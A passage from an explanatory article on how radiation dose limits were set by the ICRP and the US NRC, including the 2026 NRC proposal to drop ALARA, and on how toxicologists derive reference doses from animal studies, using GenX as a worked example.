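| 50 mSv (1977 data) | 2.4 Sv | 2.9% | not given | 0.3 to 0.5 years |

A rough calculation for 20 mSv comes close to the ICRP's result:

0.02 Sv × 47 years = 0.94 Sv

0.94 Sv × 4% per Sv = 3.8%

The ICRP got its own figure, 3.6%, by adding up the risk at each age. A worker who dies of such a cancer loses 13 years of life on average, so the average loss across all workers is 3.6% of 13 years, or about half a year. Non-fatal cancers and hereditary effects bring the total detriment to 5%.

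A risk of 1 in 1,000 a year adds up to 4.7% over 47 years, which is between the 3.6% risk at 20 mSv a year and the 5.3% risk at 30 mSv a year. The risk of death alone reaches 1 in 1,000 a year at about 25 mSv a year, because 0.025 Sv × 4% per Sv is 1 in 1,000. Total detriment is already slightly above 1 in 1,000 at 20 mSv a year.

The result also depends on what "per year" means, because the risk of dying from the extra cancers changes with age. Under the multiplicative model, these deaths peak at about age 78, long after retirement. If the line applies to each year of life separately, someone who receives 50 mSv a year crosses it in their mid-fifties, and someone who receives 20 mSv a year crosses it in their sixties. The ICRP therefore had to decide, without a formula, whether a risk of dying at 75 matters as much as a risk of dying at 40.

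It chose to weigh all the consequences together. It judged 50 mSv a year "probably too high", because a worker would have more than an 8% chance of dying from the job and would lose over a year of life expectancy. It added that many radiation occupations were new and should set an example. On the other side, it noted that even 50 mSv a year changed the death rate at any age by less than the difference between men and women. It concluded that the total over a working life should not exceed about 1 Sv, which averages 20 mSv a year.

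### A tied vote

The ICRP still had to turn 1 Sv into a rule that employers could apply. It rejected a lifetime limit because employers could let workers receive most of it in their first few years, and someone would have to decide what to do with workers who reached it by forty. A strict annual limit avoids both problems but doesn't allow for a year of unusually high exposure.

Clarke, then a member of the ICRP's main Commission, reports that the drafting group proposed a single limit of 20 mSv in any year. The twelve members split six to six, in the Commission's only vote that he knows of. The chairman, Dan Beninson, favoured the proposal but would not use his casting vote. Members agreed to average the limit over five years so that 50 mSv would still be permissible in a single year. An ICRP summary of one of its meetings records the proposal as 20 mSv a year "with some provision to allow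 year to year flexibility".

The final recommendation was 100 mSv over five years, with no more than 50 mSv in any one year. A worker who receives 50 mSv in the first year can therefore average at most 12.5 mSv a year over the next four. Both versions allow the same total over a career, so the lifetime risks in the table apply to both. The members disagreed about how much employers should be allowed to vary doses from year to year, so the vote does not show that half of them would have tolerated two and a half times the lifetime risk.

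### One millisievert for the public

The ICRP could calculate the consequences for the public just as easily, but found it much harder to say when they became unacceptable. According to Clarke, people commonly regard a risk of 1 in a million a year as trivial, and may start to object when others impose a risk approaching 1 in 10,000. At 5% per sievert, those risks correspond to 0.02 mSv and 2 mSv a year, a hundredfold range that is too wide to help much in choosing a limit.

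The ICRP examined doses of between 1 and 5 mSv a year, received throughout life. For 1 mSv, the coefficient gives:

0.001 Sv × 5% per Sv = 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000 a year

0.001 Sv × 75 years × 5% per Sv = about 0.4% over a lifetime

Clarke also gives a lifetime risk of 0.4%, a relative increase of about 2% in a person's natural chance of dying of cancer. His figure for the average annual risk is a little lower, at about 3 in 100,000.

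The ICRP thought these results offered "no easy basis for a judgement", though they suggested a limit not much above 1 mSv. Its figures for death rates seemed to support a higher limit. Among men of 70 who had received 5 mSv every year since birth, radiation would add about 700 deaths per million a year to the 35,000 expected anyway, an increase of 2%.

The ICRP based the 1 mSv limit for the public partly on natural background radiation. Excluding radon, whose levels vary greatly from house to house, natural sources give people about 1 mSv a year. The figure is at least twice that at high altitudes and in some geological areas, so an extra 1 mSv a year is about the difference between living there and living in an ordinary town. Without claiming that background radiation is harmless, the ICRP argued that it makes only a small contribution to ill health and that its variation from place to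 place can "hardly be called unacceptable".

This is a weak argument about what an operator may impose on its neighbours. People put up with cosmic rays because nobody can stop them. The ICRP relied on the same distinction when it explained that its limit did not make higher doses from radon in homes unacceptable, because the radon was already there and nobody had chosen it. If choice matters that much, people's tolerance of natural radiation is weak evidence that they would tolerate a power station's discharges. But the comparison gave the ICRP a much narrower range than the risk figures had. In an annex to its 1990 recommendations, the ICRP acknowledged that natural variation, together with the need to stay well below the doses that cause tissue reactions, may determine a limit more precisely than "a somewhat arbitrarily chosen risk limit".

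The public limits for the skin and the lens of the eye involved even less calculation. The ICRP set them at a tenth of the limits for workers and called the factor of ten "arbitrary". Clarke recalls much debate about this, since an injury with a threshold dose ought to have the same threshold for everyone. The ICRP argued that children might be at least twice as sensitive and that the public could be exposed for about twice as long, which together account for a factor of about four.

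### Did the number come before the reasons?

Critics said at the time that the ICRP had not cut the limit for workers enough. Friends of the Earth (1990), an environmental campaign group, complained that the ICRP now accepted a risk four to five times higher than before without recommending "a meaningful reduction in the dose limits". It pointed out that three years earlier the UK's National Radiological Protection Board had advised a limit of 15 mSv a year.

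The ICRP's own table supports this complaint, since it shows that the estimated risk of working at the limit rose even though the limit fell. On the 1977 data, a career at the old limit of 50 mSv a year carried a 2.9% risk of fatal cancer. On the 1990 data, a career at the new limit of 20 mSv a year carried a 3.6% risk. Holding the risk at 2.9% would have required a limit of about 16 mSv, close to the British figure. Cutting the limit in proportion to the rise in the coefficient, from 1% to 4% per sievert, would have lowered it to 12.5 mSv.

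The public limit is open to the same objection. The NRC notes that the ICRP published its new recommendation for the public in 1985, five years before it adopted the higher coefficient. In 1977, a dose of 1 mSv a year corresponded to a risk of 1 in 100,000, the top of the range that the ICRP thought people would accept. By 1990, the same dose corresponded to a risk of 1 in 20,000, five times as high, but the ICRP accepted the higher risk and kept the figure of 1 mSv.

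For workers, there is a good reply. The ICRP points out that nobody used the 2.9% figure to set the limit in 1977, when the test was the average risk across the workforce. A fairer comparison applies that test to the new coefficient. At 4% per sievert, an average dose of 2.5 mSv meets the benchmark of 1 in 10,000 a year. The old method set the limit at ten times the average, so it would have given 25 mSv, slightly higher than the 20 mSv from the new method. Risk at the limit rose mainly because the 1977 limit had been stricter than its own test required. This defence covers only the worker limit, and it assumes that average doses would have stayed at a tenth of the limit and that 1 in 10,000 was still a fair benchmark for a safe industry in 1990.

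More broadly, the ICRP denied that a limit can be derived from risk alone. It said that its choice "necessarily includes social judgements", which might differ from one society to another. It thought that even if everyone agreed on a reference risk, the validity of deriving a dose limit from it would be "more apparent than real". This is candid, but it leaves outsiders with little to check. They can repeat the calculation that gives 3.6% for 20 mSv and 5.3% for 30 mSv, but not the judgement that the first is just tolerable and the second is not. The table also has no entry for 15 or 25 mSv. The risk estimates were strong enough to rule out 50 mSv, but the ICRP had to choose on other grounds within a range of perhaps 10 to 25 mSv.

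### Why the limits stayed the same in 2007

When the ICRP next revised its recommendations, in 2007, its estimate of total detriment for the whole population had fallen from 7.3% to 5.7% per sievert. Adjusting the limits in proportion would have raised the worker limit to about 26 mSv and the public limit to about 1.3 mSv. The ICRP kept both limits unchanged because it judged that they still gave an appropriate level of protection.

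The estimate for cancer had changed little, and the ICRP also values keeping its recommendations stable. It had written in 1990 that frequent changes "would only cause confusion". The tolerability approach makes it easier to keep a limit unchanged, because a risk that was barely tolerable is still tolerable after it falls by a fifth.

Revisions to the coefficient have therefore had uneven effects. The fivefold rise confirmed in 1990 lowered the limit for workers, but the possible doubling in 1987 and the decrease in 2007 did not change the limits. If the ICRP stopped halving its risk estimate for low doses and slow exposure, the lifetime risk of fatal cancer at 20 mSv a year would be roughly 7% on the 1990 figures, well above the 4.7% implied by an annual risk of 1 in 1,000. The ICRP would then have to lower the limit or explain why it now tolerated more risk.

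### Why the US kept 50 mSv for workers

The US limit for workers is still 50 mSv a year, partly because of timing. The NRC spent the 1980s rewriting its rules around the ICRP's 1977 recommendations and finished in 1991. It had time to include the 1 mSv limit for the public, which the ICRP had published in 1985. The ICRP recommended the 20 mSv limit for workers as the rewrite was ending, and the NRC decided against adopting it, citing its regulatory experience. According to the foreword to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency report, the US also did not think it right to revise a system it had only just finished.

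In 2008, NRC staff recommended aligning the agency's rules with the ICRP's 2007 recommendations. In 2012, the commissioners who run the agency agreed to update the methods for calculating doses, but refused to let the staff develop a case for lowering the limit for workers. A 2014 request for comments on this narrower revision drew 90 individual responses and about 3,000 form letters. The staff found that most did not support it, largely because the writers doubted that the safety benefits would justify the costs. The NRC dropped the project in 2016, saying that the existing rules gave adequate protection.

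Others have pushed for higher limits. Three petitions in 2015 asked the NRC to double the worker limit to 100 mSv and raise the public limit to the same level, arguing that low doses are beneficial. The NRC rejected them in 2021. A later report from Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, also recommended higher limits for both groups, according to the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA*.

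By the ICRP's 1990 figures, an American worker who received the maximum permitted dose every year from 18 to 65 would have an 8.6% chance of dying of a cancer caused by the work, more than twice the risk at the ICRP's limit. In July 2026, the NRC proposed new rules that would keep the basic annual limits at 50 mSv for workers and 1 mSv for the public. The rules would let some workers exceed the annual limit if their total dose over several years stayed within bounds, and allow higher limits for members of the public case by case. They would also remove ALARA from the regulations, because the NRC considers compliance with the limits adequate protection.

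## Why is it not enough to stay below the dose limit?

A worker who receives 21 mSv every year runs almost the same risk as one who receives 19 mSv, although only the higher dose exceeds the ICRP's limit. The limit marks only where the ICRP begins to consider a dose unacceptable, and under the LNT model lower doses still carry some risk. An employer who could cheaply reduce that risk has no good excuse not to. The ICRP therefore combines the limit with other duties that apply at any dose.

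### Justification, optimisation and constraints

Before considering the size of the dose, whoever decides to expose people to radiation must expect the decision to do more good than harm. This requirement is called justification. A company that made toys glow with radioactive paint might give each child far less than 1 mSv a year and still fail this test, because a brighter toy isn't worth even a small risk of cancer. Regulators mostly apply the test to whole activities. The NRC, for example, treats the laws that permit nuclear power, together with its own rules and licensing process, as enough to justify the resulting exposures.

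Once an activity is justified, the principle of optimisation requires operators to keep the likelihood of exposure, the number of people exposed and the size of their doses as low as reasonably achievable (ALARA), taking economic and social factors into account. The ICRP's 1959 wording was "as low as practicable". The duty needs a qualifier like "reasonably" or "practicable" because, under the linear no-threshold (LNT) model, every remaining dose carries some risk, so an operator required simply to minimise risk could never stop reducing doses.

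A dose constraint is a cap on what one source may give to any one person. Planners set it below the limit and discard any option that would exceed the constraint. This addresses two problems that optimisation does not solve. If someone lives near two plants and gets 0.7 mSv a year from each, both operators are below the public limit of 1 mSv, but their neighbour receives 1.4 mSv. Also, the cheapest way to reduce a workforce's total dose may be to give most of it to a few people. The NRC applies a constraint of 0.1 mSv a year, a tenth of its public limit, to radioactive releases to the air from many of the sites it licenses.

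### Putting a price on a sievert

To optimise, someone has to decide how much money is reasonable to spend on reducing doses. The NRC's current figure is $5,200 per person-rem avoided, in 2014 dollars, or $520,000 per person-sievert. A person-sievert is a total of one sievert across a group, such as 1 mSv to each of 1,000 people. The NRC multiplied the value of a statistical life, which reflects what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death, by the risk of fatal cancer per unit of dose. If that risk is 5% per sievert, the NRC's figure values preventing one death at about $10.4 million.

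Suppose 20 people are going to repair a pump and each will receive 3 mSv. For $12,000, their employer could install shielding that cuts each dose to 1 mSv:

20 people × 2 mSv = 0.04 person-Sv avoided

0.04 person-Sv × $520,000 = $20,800

The shielding is worth more than it costs, so the employer should install it. A second layer, also costing $12,000, would cut each dose from 1 mSv to 0.5 mSv:

20 people × 0.5 mSv = 0.01 person-Sv avoided

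0.01 person-Sv × $520,000 = $5,200

The employer can reasonably skip the second layer. A real planner would also subtract the dose workers receive while installing the shielding. All 20 people were far below the limit from the start, so an employer concerned only with the limit would have bought neither layer.

New evidence affects the price more directly than it affects the dose limits. If the ICRP stopped halving its risk estimate for slow exposures and the NRC followed, the price of a person-sievert would roughly double. The second layer would then be worth $10,400, almost enough to justify it. The price also depends on LNT, because it values each millisievert equally at any dose. If there were instead a threshold at 10 mSv, below which radiation did no harm, both layers would be worthless.

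LNT matters most when a very large number of people receive a very small dose. Preventing a dose of 0.01 mSv is worth $5.20 for one person and $5.2 million for a million people. The World Nuclear Association, an industry body, objects to regulating such doses at all. World Nuclear News' *New approach to very low radiation doses needed, says nuclear industry* (2026) reports its complaint of a "double standard", in which regulators control planned exposures from human-made sources however small they are, but not the doses people get from food, the environment or flights. Optimisation already addresses part of this complaint, since almost any measure to protect one person from such a dose costs more than $5.20. The complaint still applies to the case of a million people, because the $5.2 million depends on adding up risks that no study can detect.

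### How far below the limits do people stay?

In the ICRP's 1977 figures, the average worker received 5 mSv a year, a tenth of the limit. Using the 1990 risk coefficient for workers, someone who received that dose every year from age 18 to 65 would have a lifetime risk of fatal cancer of about 0.9%, about a tenth of the risk at the limit.

Doses to the public can be an even smaller fraction of the limit. The NRC cites EPA surveys of the doses from airborne releases at 412 licensed sites. At most sites the dose was no more than 0.01 mSv a year, a hundredth of the public limit, and none exceeded 0.1 mSv. The surveys date from 1989, so they are weak evidence about current emissions.

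These gaps don't prove that optimisation works, because some jobs would involve little radiation under any rules. But the NRC says that ALARA, as written in its current regulations, "has generally led to low overall radiation doses". The ICRP's 1977 argument for 50 mSv also relied on the gap. At today's coefficient of 4% per sievert for workers, an average of 20 mSv a year would mean an annual risk of 1 in 1,250, eight times the ICRP's benchmark for safe industries. A country that keeps the 50 mSv limit but drops the duty to stay well below it therefore needs a new argument for the limit.

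### The US government turns against ALARA

President Trump signed Executive Order 14300 in May 2025 as part of a plan to expand US nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts to 400 by 2050. The order directed the NRC to reconsider both LNT and ALARA and to "specifically consider adopting determinate radiation limits". With a determinate limit, a regulator would apply a pass-or-fail test to doses and put less weight on other precautions. The Energy Department, which has its own radiation rules, dropped ALARA in January 2026. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the department did not adopt a direct replacement, and its reasons included reducing "economic and operational burdens".

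The NRC's July 2026 proposal rejected determinate limits for cancer. It argued that such limits make sense for skin burns because regulators can set them some way below the threshold dose, but it found no scientific consensus that a threshold exists for cancer. It also cited a 2020 analysis of low-dose studies, which concluded that any threshold would be no higher than 10 mSv. That is well below the US worker limit of 50 mSv a year, so the limit might not be safe even if a threshold were discovered. The NRC accepted that LNT has weaknesses at very low doses but found no alternative ready for use in regulation.

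The NRC nevertheless proposed to replace ALARA in its regulations with a "graded approach to dose management", in which employers take more precautions as expected doses pass fixed levels. Employers must train workers in radiation safety above 1 mSv a year, monitor each worker's dose above 5 mSv, and use a special procedure to go above 50 mSv. These steps mostly repeat existing requirements. The NRC says it will publish guidance on further measures, such as shielding and extra planning, and that employers may use the $5,200 figure to decide whether a measure is worth its cost. Operators could skip the analysis for public doses they expected to be below 0.25 mSv a year.

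The graded approach would also change why operators reduce doses. Under ALARA they do so because a smaller dose means a smaller risk, whereas the new aim would be to make sure nobody exceeds the limit. The NRC writes that reducing public doses below the limit is, in itself, "not necessary for ensuring the public health and safety."

This position is consistent, since the NRC can accept that some risk remains below the limit and still judge it small enough. The judgement is easier to defend for the public, whose lifetime risk at the limit is about 0.4%, than for workers. In a press release, the NRC (2026) describes its limits in general as "well below levels associated with known health effects". That is hard to reconcile with the worker limit of 50 mSv a year, because two years at that limit bring a worker to 100 mSv, about where epidemiologists begin to observe extra cancers.

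### Does ALARA lack a stopping point?

The NRC mainly objects to how people apply ALARA. It says that operators and inspectors have come to expect any available reduction in dose, "without a reasonable stopping point", and that such a subjective standard invites inconsistent enforcement. When it rejected petitions to abolish ALARA in 2021, it answered similar complaints by saying that a company complies if it takes reasonable measures, even if its doses could be lower. It still considers that reading correct but now thinks that practice no longer matches it. As evidence, it says that companies differ widely in what they will pay to avoid a given dose, and that their figures are generally well above its own.

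That suggests overspending by the NRC's standard, although a company may have other reasons to pay more, such as keeping experienced staff available for later jobs. It is also unclear why the solution has to be a new regulation. The Environmental Protection Network, a group of former EPA staff and appointees, argues in *EPN Comments on Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework* (2026) that the NRC could keep ALARA and publish guidance with explicit stopping rules. The NRC thinks that clarifying ALARA alone would not solve the problem permanently, yet it plans to put its own stopping rule, the existing price per person-rem, in guidance. Deleting ALARA would give companies more legal certainty, because inspectors could no longer cite the duty against them. But deletion alone would not make "reasonable" easier to define, and the Network notes that the NRC still relies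 on the word throughout.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, a US advocacy group, raises a more fundamental objection in *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* (2026). It welcomes the NRC's decision to keep LNT but argues that dropping ALARA contradicts that decision. In its view, if every dose carries some risk, companies that save money on shielding will pass that risk on to workers and neighbours. Edwin Lyman, who directs the group's work on nuclear power safety, says the rule would permit higher exposures "just to save the nuclear industry money".

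Whether doses would rise is uncertain. The NRC says that existing safety programmes would comply with the new rules, so no company would have to change anything. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, expects no major changes at existing large reactors but thinks companies building smaller ones could move faster (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*). A weaker duty could also have the longest-lasting effects at new reactors, because shielding that designers leave out is expensive to add later.

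### Do the savings outweigh the extra dose?

The NRC estimates that its changes would save the industry about $9.53 million a year, state regulators $244,000 and itself $704,000. The Environmental Protection Network calculates that the industry's share comes to about $560 a year for each of more than 17,000 licences, which it considers far too little to bring about a nuclear revival. The NRC replies in effect that some benefits cannot be quantified, and the few companies designing reactors could save much more than the average. But the NRC also gives no figure for the harm. The Environmental Protection Network quotes a draft analysis in which the NRC lists increased exposure of workers and the public under "benefits", with health effects "of unknown magnitude" that it expects to be minimal.

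The NRC's own price gives a rough idea of how much extra exposure would cancel out the savings:

$10.5 million ÷ $520,000 per person-Sv = about 20 person-Sv a year

Spread over 100,000 workers, that is 0.2 mSv each, or 0.4% of the annual limit. At the NRC's valuation, the harm from a larger increase would outweigh the quantified savings. That valuation is in 2014 dollars, so adjusting it for inflation would lower the break-even point further. The rule could therefore fail the NRC's own test without anyone coming close to a dose limit.

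The analysis of the proposed constraint on releases to the air has the same gap. The NRC would let operators use 0.25 mSv a year instead of 0.1 mSv, and operators could apply for a higher figure if cutting their releases cost too much. The NRC estimates that 70 years at the constraint would carry a fatal cancer risk of 8.7 in 10,000, up from 3.5 in 10,000. The Environmental Protection Network says that the EPA considered 0.25 mSv when it set its own standard and rejected it as too high, because it was aiming for a risk of about 1 in 10,000. It also argues that if the old surveys are still accurate, every site already meets the stricter constraint and has little to gain from a looser one. If some sites need the looser constraint, it says, the NRC should state how many, and how many people live near them.

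Operators could also stay within an unchanged limit more easily by calculating doses differently. The NRC would let them choose among several methods without applying for permission each time. According to its draft analysis, one newer method generally gives doses about 30% lower for gamma and neutron radiation of a given energy. An operator who switched to it could have 43% more radiation at the same calculated dose, since 1 ÷ 0.7 is about 1.43. The older method may have overstated the dose, in which case the change corrects an error, so the Environmental Protection Network is too quick to treat it simply as permission to expose people to more radiation. Even so, people could receive more radiation than before under the same limit.

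The NRC missed the executive order's 18-month deadline for finishing the rule. Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026) gives the deadline as 23 November 2026, the date an earlier NRC schedule had set for the final rule. The public comment period closed on 31 August, and the next day Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) listed 17 February 2027 as the new date. In early December 2026 the rule was still a proposal, and ALARA remained a legal duty for the companies and hospitals that the NRC licenses.

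## How does toxicology set a safe level without data on human harm?

Toxicologists rarely have data on a food additive or industrial chemical comparable to the data on atomic bomb survivors. They usually have a handful of studies on rats or mice, from which they must estimate how much a person can safely take in every day for life. This estimate is called the reference dose (RfD) in the US and an acceptable or tolerable daily intake by most regulators elsewhere.

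### From an animal study to a daily intake

Toxicologists first choose a critical effect, normally the harmful effect that appears at the lowest dose across all the reliable studies, provided that it could also occur in people. An intake low enough to prevent this effect should prevent the others as well.

They then choose a point of departure, the dose from which the calculation starts. The traditional choice is the no observed adverse effect level (NOAEL), the highest tested dose at which a study found no adverse effect. If even the lowest tested dose did harm, they have to start from that dose, the lowest observed adverse effect level (LOAEL). Where the data allow, many now prefer a benchmark dose, read off a curve fitted to the results.

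Finally, they divide the point of departure by up to five uncertainty factors:

RfD = point of departure ÷ (*A* × *H* × *S* × *L* × *D*)

| Factor | What it allows for | Usual value |
|---|---|---|
| *A* | People may be more sensitive than the test animals | 10, or 3 after an adjustment for body size |
| *H* | Some people are more sensitive than others | 10 |
| *S* | The study covered only a short part of the animals' lives | 1 to 10 |
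| *L* | The calculation starts from a LOAEL because the study found no harmless dose | 1 to 10 |
| *D* | Important studies are missing | 1 to 10 |

Suppose a lifetime study in rats gives a NOAEL of 5 mg/kg/day. The first two factors multiply to 100 and the others are 1, so the reference dose is 0.05 mg/kg/day, or 3 mg a day for a 60 kg adult. If the study had lasted only 90 days, another factor of 10 could lower the adult's dose to 0.3 mg a day, even though the chemical would be no more toxic.

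The calculation doesn't use a tolerable level of risk or a curve relating dose to harm in people, so the result can't be used to infer a probability of harm. It also assumes that the substance does no harm below some dose, which regulators do not usually assume for chemicals that cause cancer by damaging DNA.

### Why a NOAEL can hide an effect

If a laboratory gives a chemical to 10 rats and finds kidney damage in four of them, compared with none in 10 untreated rats, the difference is not statistically significant by a common test (Fisher's exact test, two-sided, at the 5% level). Unless a pathologist objected, the dose could be reported as a NOAEL even though it affected 40% of the animals. With 50 rats in each group, six cases against none would be significant, so a dose could qualify only if it affected 10% or fewer. A laboratory that uses fewer animals is therefore likely to report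 a higher NOAEL, which leads to a looser limit. *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment* (2013), a review of how the factors developed, reports that some NOAELs coincide with effects as large as 25%.

The NOAEL also depends on which doses the laboratory tested. *Integration of mechanistic and repeat dose toxicity data* (Thompson, Heintz and colleagues, 2026) uses an 18-month mouse study of HFPO-DA, a chemical used to make fluoropolymers and better known by the trade name GenX. The mice received 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.5 or 5 mg/kg/day. Pathologists found a loss of sperm-producing cells in none of the males in the three lowest groups, in 9 of 42 at 0.5 mg and in 22 of 34 at 5 mg. The NOAEL is therefore 0.1 mg, but the laboratory tested nothing between 0.1 and 0.5 mg. If it had also tested 0.3 mg and found no cases, the NOAEL would have been three times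 as high. The result at 0.1 mg also doesn't prove that this dose is harmless, because if the true rate were 6%, a group of 43 mice would still show no cases about 7% of the time.

The benchmark dose makes better use of the same data. Toxicologists choose a size of effect, often a 10% extra risk, meaning the dose harms a tenth of the animals that would otherwise have been unharmed. They fit a curve to the results at every dose and find the dose at which it reaches 10%. The lower confidence limit on that dose, called the BMDL₁₀, becomes the point of departure. For the mouse testes, the confidence limits were 0.2 and 0.53 mg/kg/day, so the point of departure was 0.2. With fewer mice, the interval would have been wider and its lower end lower. With this method, a weak study therefore leads to a stricter limit, which gives companies a reason to pay for a good one.

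The BMDL₁₀ is a cautious estimate of the dose that harms one animal in ten, so the method still doesn't find a dose with no effect. It also works poorly when the data contain little information about the shape of the curve, as when no animals are ill at one dose and all are ill at the next. If no curve fits well enough, toxicologists use the NOAEL instead.

### Where the factor of 100 came from

In 1954, Lehman and Fitzhugh of the US Food and Drug Administration proposed dividing a safe dose in animals by 100 to set a safe level for people. *Dispelling urban myths* describes the choice as arbitrary. JECFA, the UN expert committee on food additives, adopted the same number in 1957, "in the absence of any evidence to the contrary". It intended the factor to cover differences in sensitivity between species, the small number of test animals compared with the number of people, the wider range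 of diseases among people, the difficulty of estimating what people eat, and the possibility that additives reinforce one another's effects.

Over the next 25 years, toxicologists came to explain the factor of 100 as 10 × 10, with one factor of 10 for the difference between animals and people and another for differences among people. This explanation no longer included the effects of mixtures, but the factor stayed at 100. In 1981, the UN's expert meeting on pesticide residues decided that interactions between pesticides required no change in its method, because the possible combinations were unlimited and there were few data on them. It did not argue that a factor of 100 was large enough to cover the interactions.

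In the early 1990s, the toxicologist Andrew Renwick split each factor of 10 further, into a factor of 4 for toxicokinetics and a factor of 2.5 for toxicodynamics. Toxicokinetics covers how much of a chemical the body absorbs, how it breaks the chemical down and how fast it gets rid of it. Toxicodynamics covers what the chemical does once it reaches an organ.

Renwick had some evidence for these figures. For five of the seven drugs and sweeteners he examined, the standard deviation of toxicokinetic measurements among healthy adults was at most 80% of the mean. If the measurements are normally distributed, a standard deviation of 80% puts the 99th percentile at 1 + (2.33 × 0.8), or about 2.9, times the mean. He rounded this up to 4 because the studies were small. But his data would have justified a factor of 10 for toxicokinetic differences between species, and suggested more than 2.5 for toxicodynamic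 differences among people. He kept the smaller figures so that the total would remain 100. Adopting his scheme, he wrote, "would not require a cataclysmic re-evaluation of all possible toxicants!" In 1994, the International Programme on Chemical Safety (IPCS), a joint programme of UN agencies, adopted a modified version that splits the factor for human differences equally, into 3.2 × 3.2.

The ICRP similarly kept its public limit at 1 mSv while its reasons for the number changed. In toxicology, Renwick regarded 10 × 10 as adequate for most chemicals rather than as a worst case, which undermines the common complaint that the factors are excessive because they multiply one worst case by another. His tentative calculations for a few substances gave totals between 1.2 and 7,500, so 100 is far more than necessary for some chemicals and too little for others.

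### Replacing a default with a measurement

Renwick's scheme is useful mainly because toxicologists can replace one part of the 100 when they have suitable data and leave the rest alone. Suppose the same dose per kilogram leaves eight times as much of a chemical in human blood as in rat blood. The default of 4 for toxicokinetic differences between species then becomes 8, and the total rises from 100 to 200. If the amounts in human and rat blood were the same, the 4 would become 1 and the total would fall to 25. Toxicologists call the replacement value a chemical-specific adjustment factor.

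EPA makes one such adjustment by default. Small animals generally clear chemicals faster for their size than large ones do, so EPA multiplies the animal dose by the fourth root of the ratio of animal to human body weight. For a 30 g mouse and a 70 kg person, this is about 0.14, or one seventh. EPA then lowers the factor for differences between species from 10 to 3, and the remaining 3 covers differences that the scaling leaves out. The combined allowance is about 7 × 3, or 21, for a mouse study and about 4 × 3, or 12, for a rat study.

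Measurements can make a limit stricter, as GenX shows. Female rats clear it about ten times as fast as male rats, so a dose may look harmless in a female because the chemical left her body quickly. Thompson and colleagues compared clearance rates in animals with rough estimates for people. For mice and male rats, the ratio of animal to human clearance was close to EPA's usual scaling, but for female rats it was about 31 instead of 4. They considered that figure uncertain and used 10, which they multiplied by the usual 3. The resulting factor of 30 for effects in female rats is two and a half times the default.

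The human data for that comparison are sparse. One male volunteer cleared half of the chemical in 2.9 days, and a group of 25 exposed workers gave a similar figure of about 3.4 days (81 hours). EPA had considered the workers' data for its own assessment and judged them insufficient to replace the default. This problem is common because a chemical-specific factor requires measurements in people, which nobody has made for most industrial chemicals.

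### One chemical, two safe levels

EPA's *Human Health Toxicity Values for Hexafluoropropylene Oxide (HFPO) Dimer Acid* (2021) set a reference dose for GenX of 0.000003 mg/kg/day. Five years later, Thompson and colleagues proposed 0.001 mg/kg/day, more than 300 times as much. Both used the standard formula and started from effects in mice.

| | EPA's 2021 value | The 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
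| Critical effect | Liver damage in females | Loss of sperm-producing cells in males |
| BMDL₁₀ in mice (mg/kg/day) | 0.09 | 0.2 |
| After scaling to people (mg/kg/day) | 0.01 | 0.029 |
| Animal to human (*A*) | 3 | 3 |
| Human differences (*H*) | 10 | 10 |
| Short study (*S*) | 10 | 1 |
| LOAEL (*L*) | 1 | 1 |
| Missing data (*D*) | 10 | 1 |
| Total factor | 3,000 | 30 |
| Reference dose (mg/kg/day) | 0.000003 | 0.001 |

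The two reference doses lead to very different levels for drinking water. To convert a reference dose into a water level, Thompson, Fitch and colleagues (2019), in *Development of an oral reference dose for the perfluorinated compound GenX*, assumed that a 70 kg adult drinks two litres a day and that water may supply a fifth of the permitted intake. On those assumptions, EPA's value allows 21 nanograms per litre and the 2026 value allows 7,000. In late 2017, 198 tap water samples from New Hanover County, North Carolina, had a median of about 50 nanograms per litre, which is more than twice the first level and less than a hundredth of the second.

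Most of the gap comes from the uncertainty factors, which differ 100-fold. The doses in mice differ only about twofold, and rounding accounts for the rest. If Thompson and colleagues had accepted EPA's liver data and kept their own total factor of 30, they would have got about 0.0004 mg/kg/day, less than half their published figure but still more than 100 times EPA's.

EPA's own limit became about 27 times stricter between its 2018 draft and the final version. Food Packaging Forum's *US EPA publishes final toxicity assessment for GenX chemicals* gives the draft value as 80 nanograms per kilogram a day, or 0.00008 mg. EPA raised the factors that allow for a short study and for missing data from 3 to 10 each. In this system 3 stands for the square root of 10, so the two changes together made the limit ten times stricter. The rest of the change came from a lower starting dose, after EPA reanalysed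 the liver damage.

### Which factors does the evidence support?

Thompson and colleagues make a good case against the factor of 10 that EPA applied because its critical study was short. The females in that study had received GenX for only about two months, and EPA assumed that a lifetime of exposure might do the same damage at a tenth of the dose. The 18-month study has since tested this assumption. Across mouse studies lasting 4 to 80 weeks, the point of departure for enlarged liver cells, the most sensitive sign of liver damage, stayed near 0.1 mg/kg/day. Duration still had some effect. At 0.1 mg/kg/day, 1 of 18 males had enlarged liver cells after nine months and 9 of 43 had them after eighteen, and the BMDL₁₀ for males at eighteen months was 0.058 mg/kg/day, somewhat below EPA's 0.09. These results support a factor of perhaps 2 rather than 10.

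The factor for missing data is harder to settle, because no experiment can show what it should be. Thompson and colleagues point out that EPA raised it even after more studies had become available. EPA (2022) explained that the new studies had increased its concern about effects on reproduction, development and the nervous system. The agency also had only 12 studies relating dose to effect, compared with almost 400 published since 2016 for PFOA and PFOS, two older chemicals from the same family. All seven outside reviewers supported the higher factor for missing data, and five of the six who answered supported the factor for a short study.

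Thompson and colleagues set the factor for missing data at 1, citing the lifetime studies now available in both rats and mice and several studies of pregnancy and offspring. No study has yet followed the effects through two generations, but they argue that one would add little. Their own earlier work is evidence that missing studies can matter. In 2019, researchers at their firm, ToxStrategies, calculated a reference dose of 0.01 mg/kg/day from a two-year study in rats. The 2026 value is a tenth of that, largely because of newer mouse studies. EPA's 2018 draft had listed the lack of a long-term mouse study as one reason for its own factor for missing data.

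If EPA removed only the factor it applied because the study was short, its value would rise to about 0.00003 mg/kg/day. The remaining gap would be about thirtyfold, and most of it would depend on how much to allow for studies that nobody has done.

### Are mouse livers a guide to human ones?

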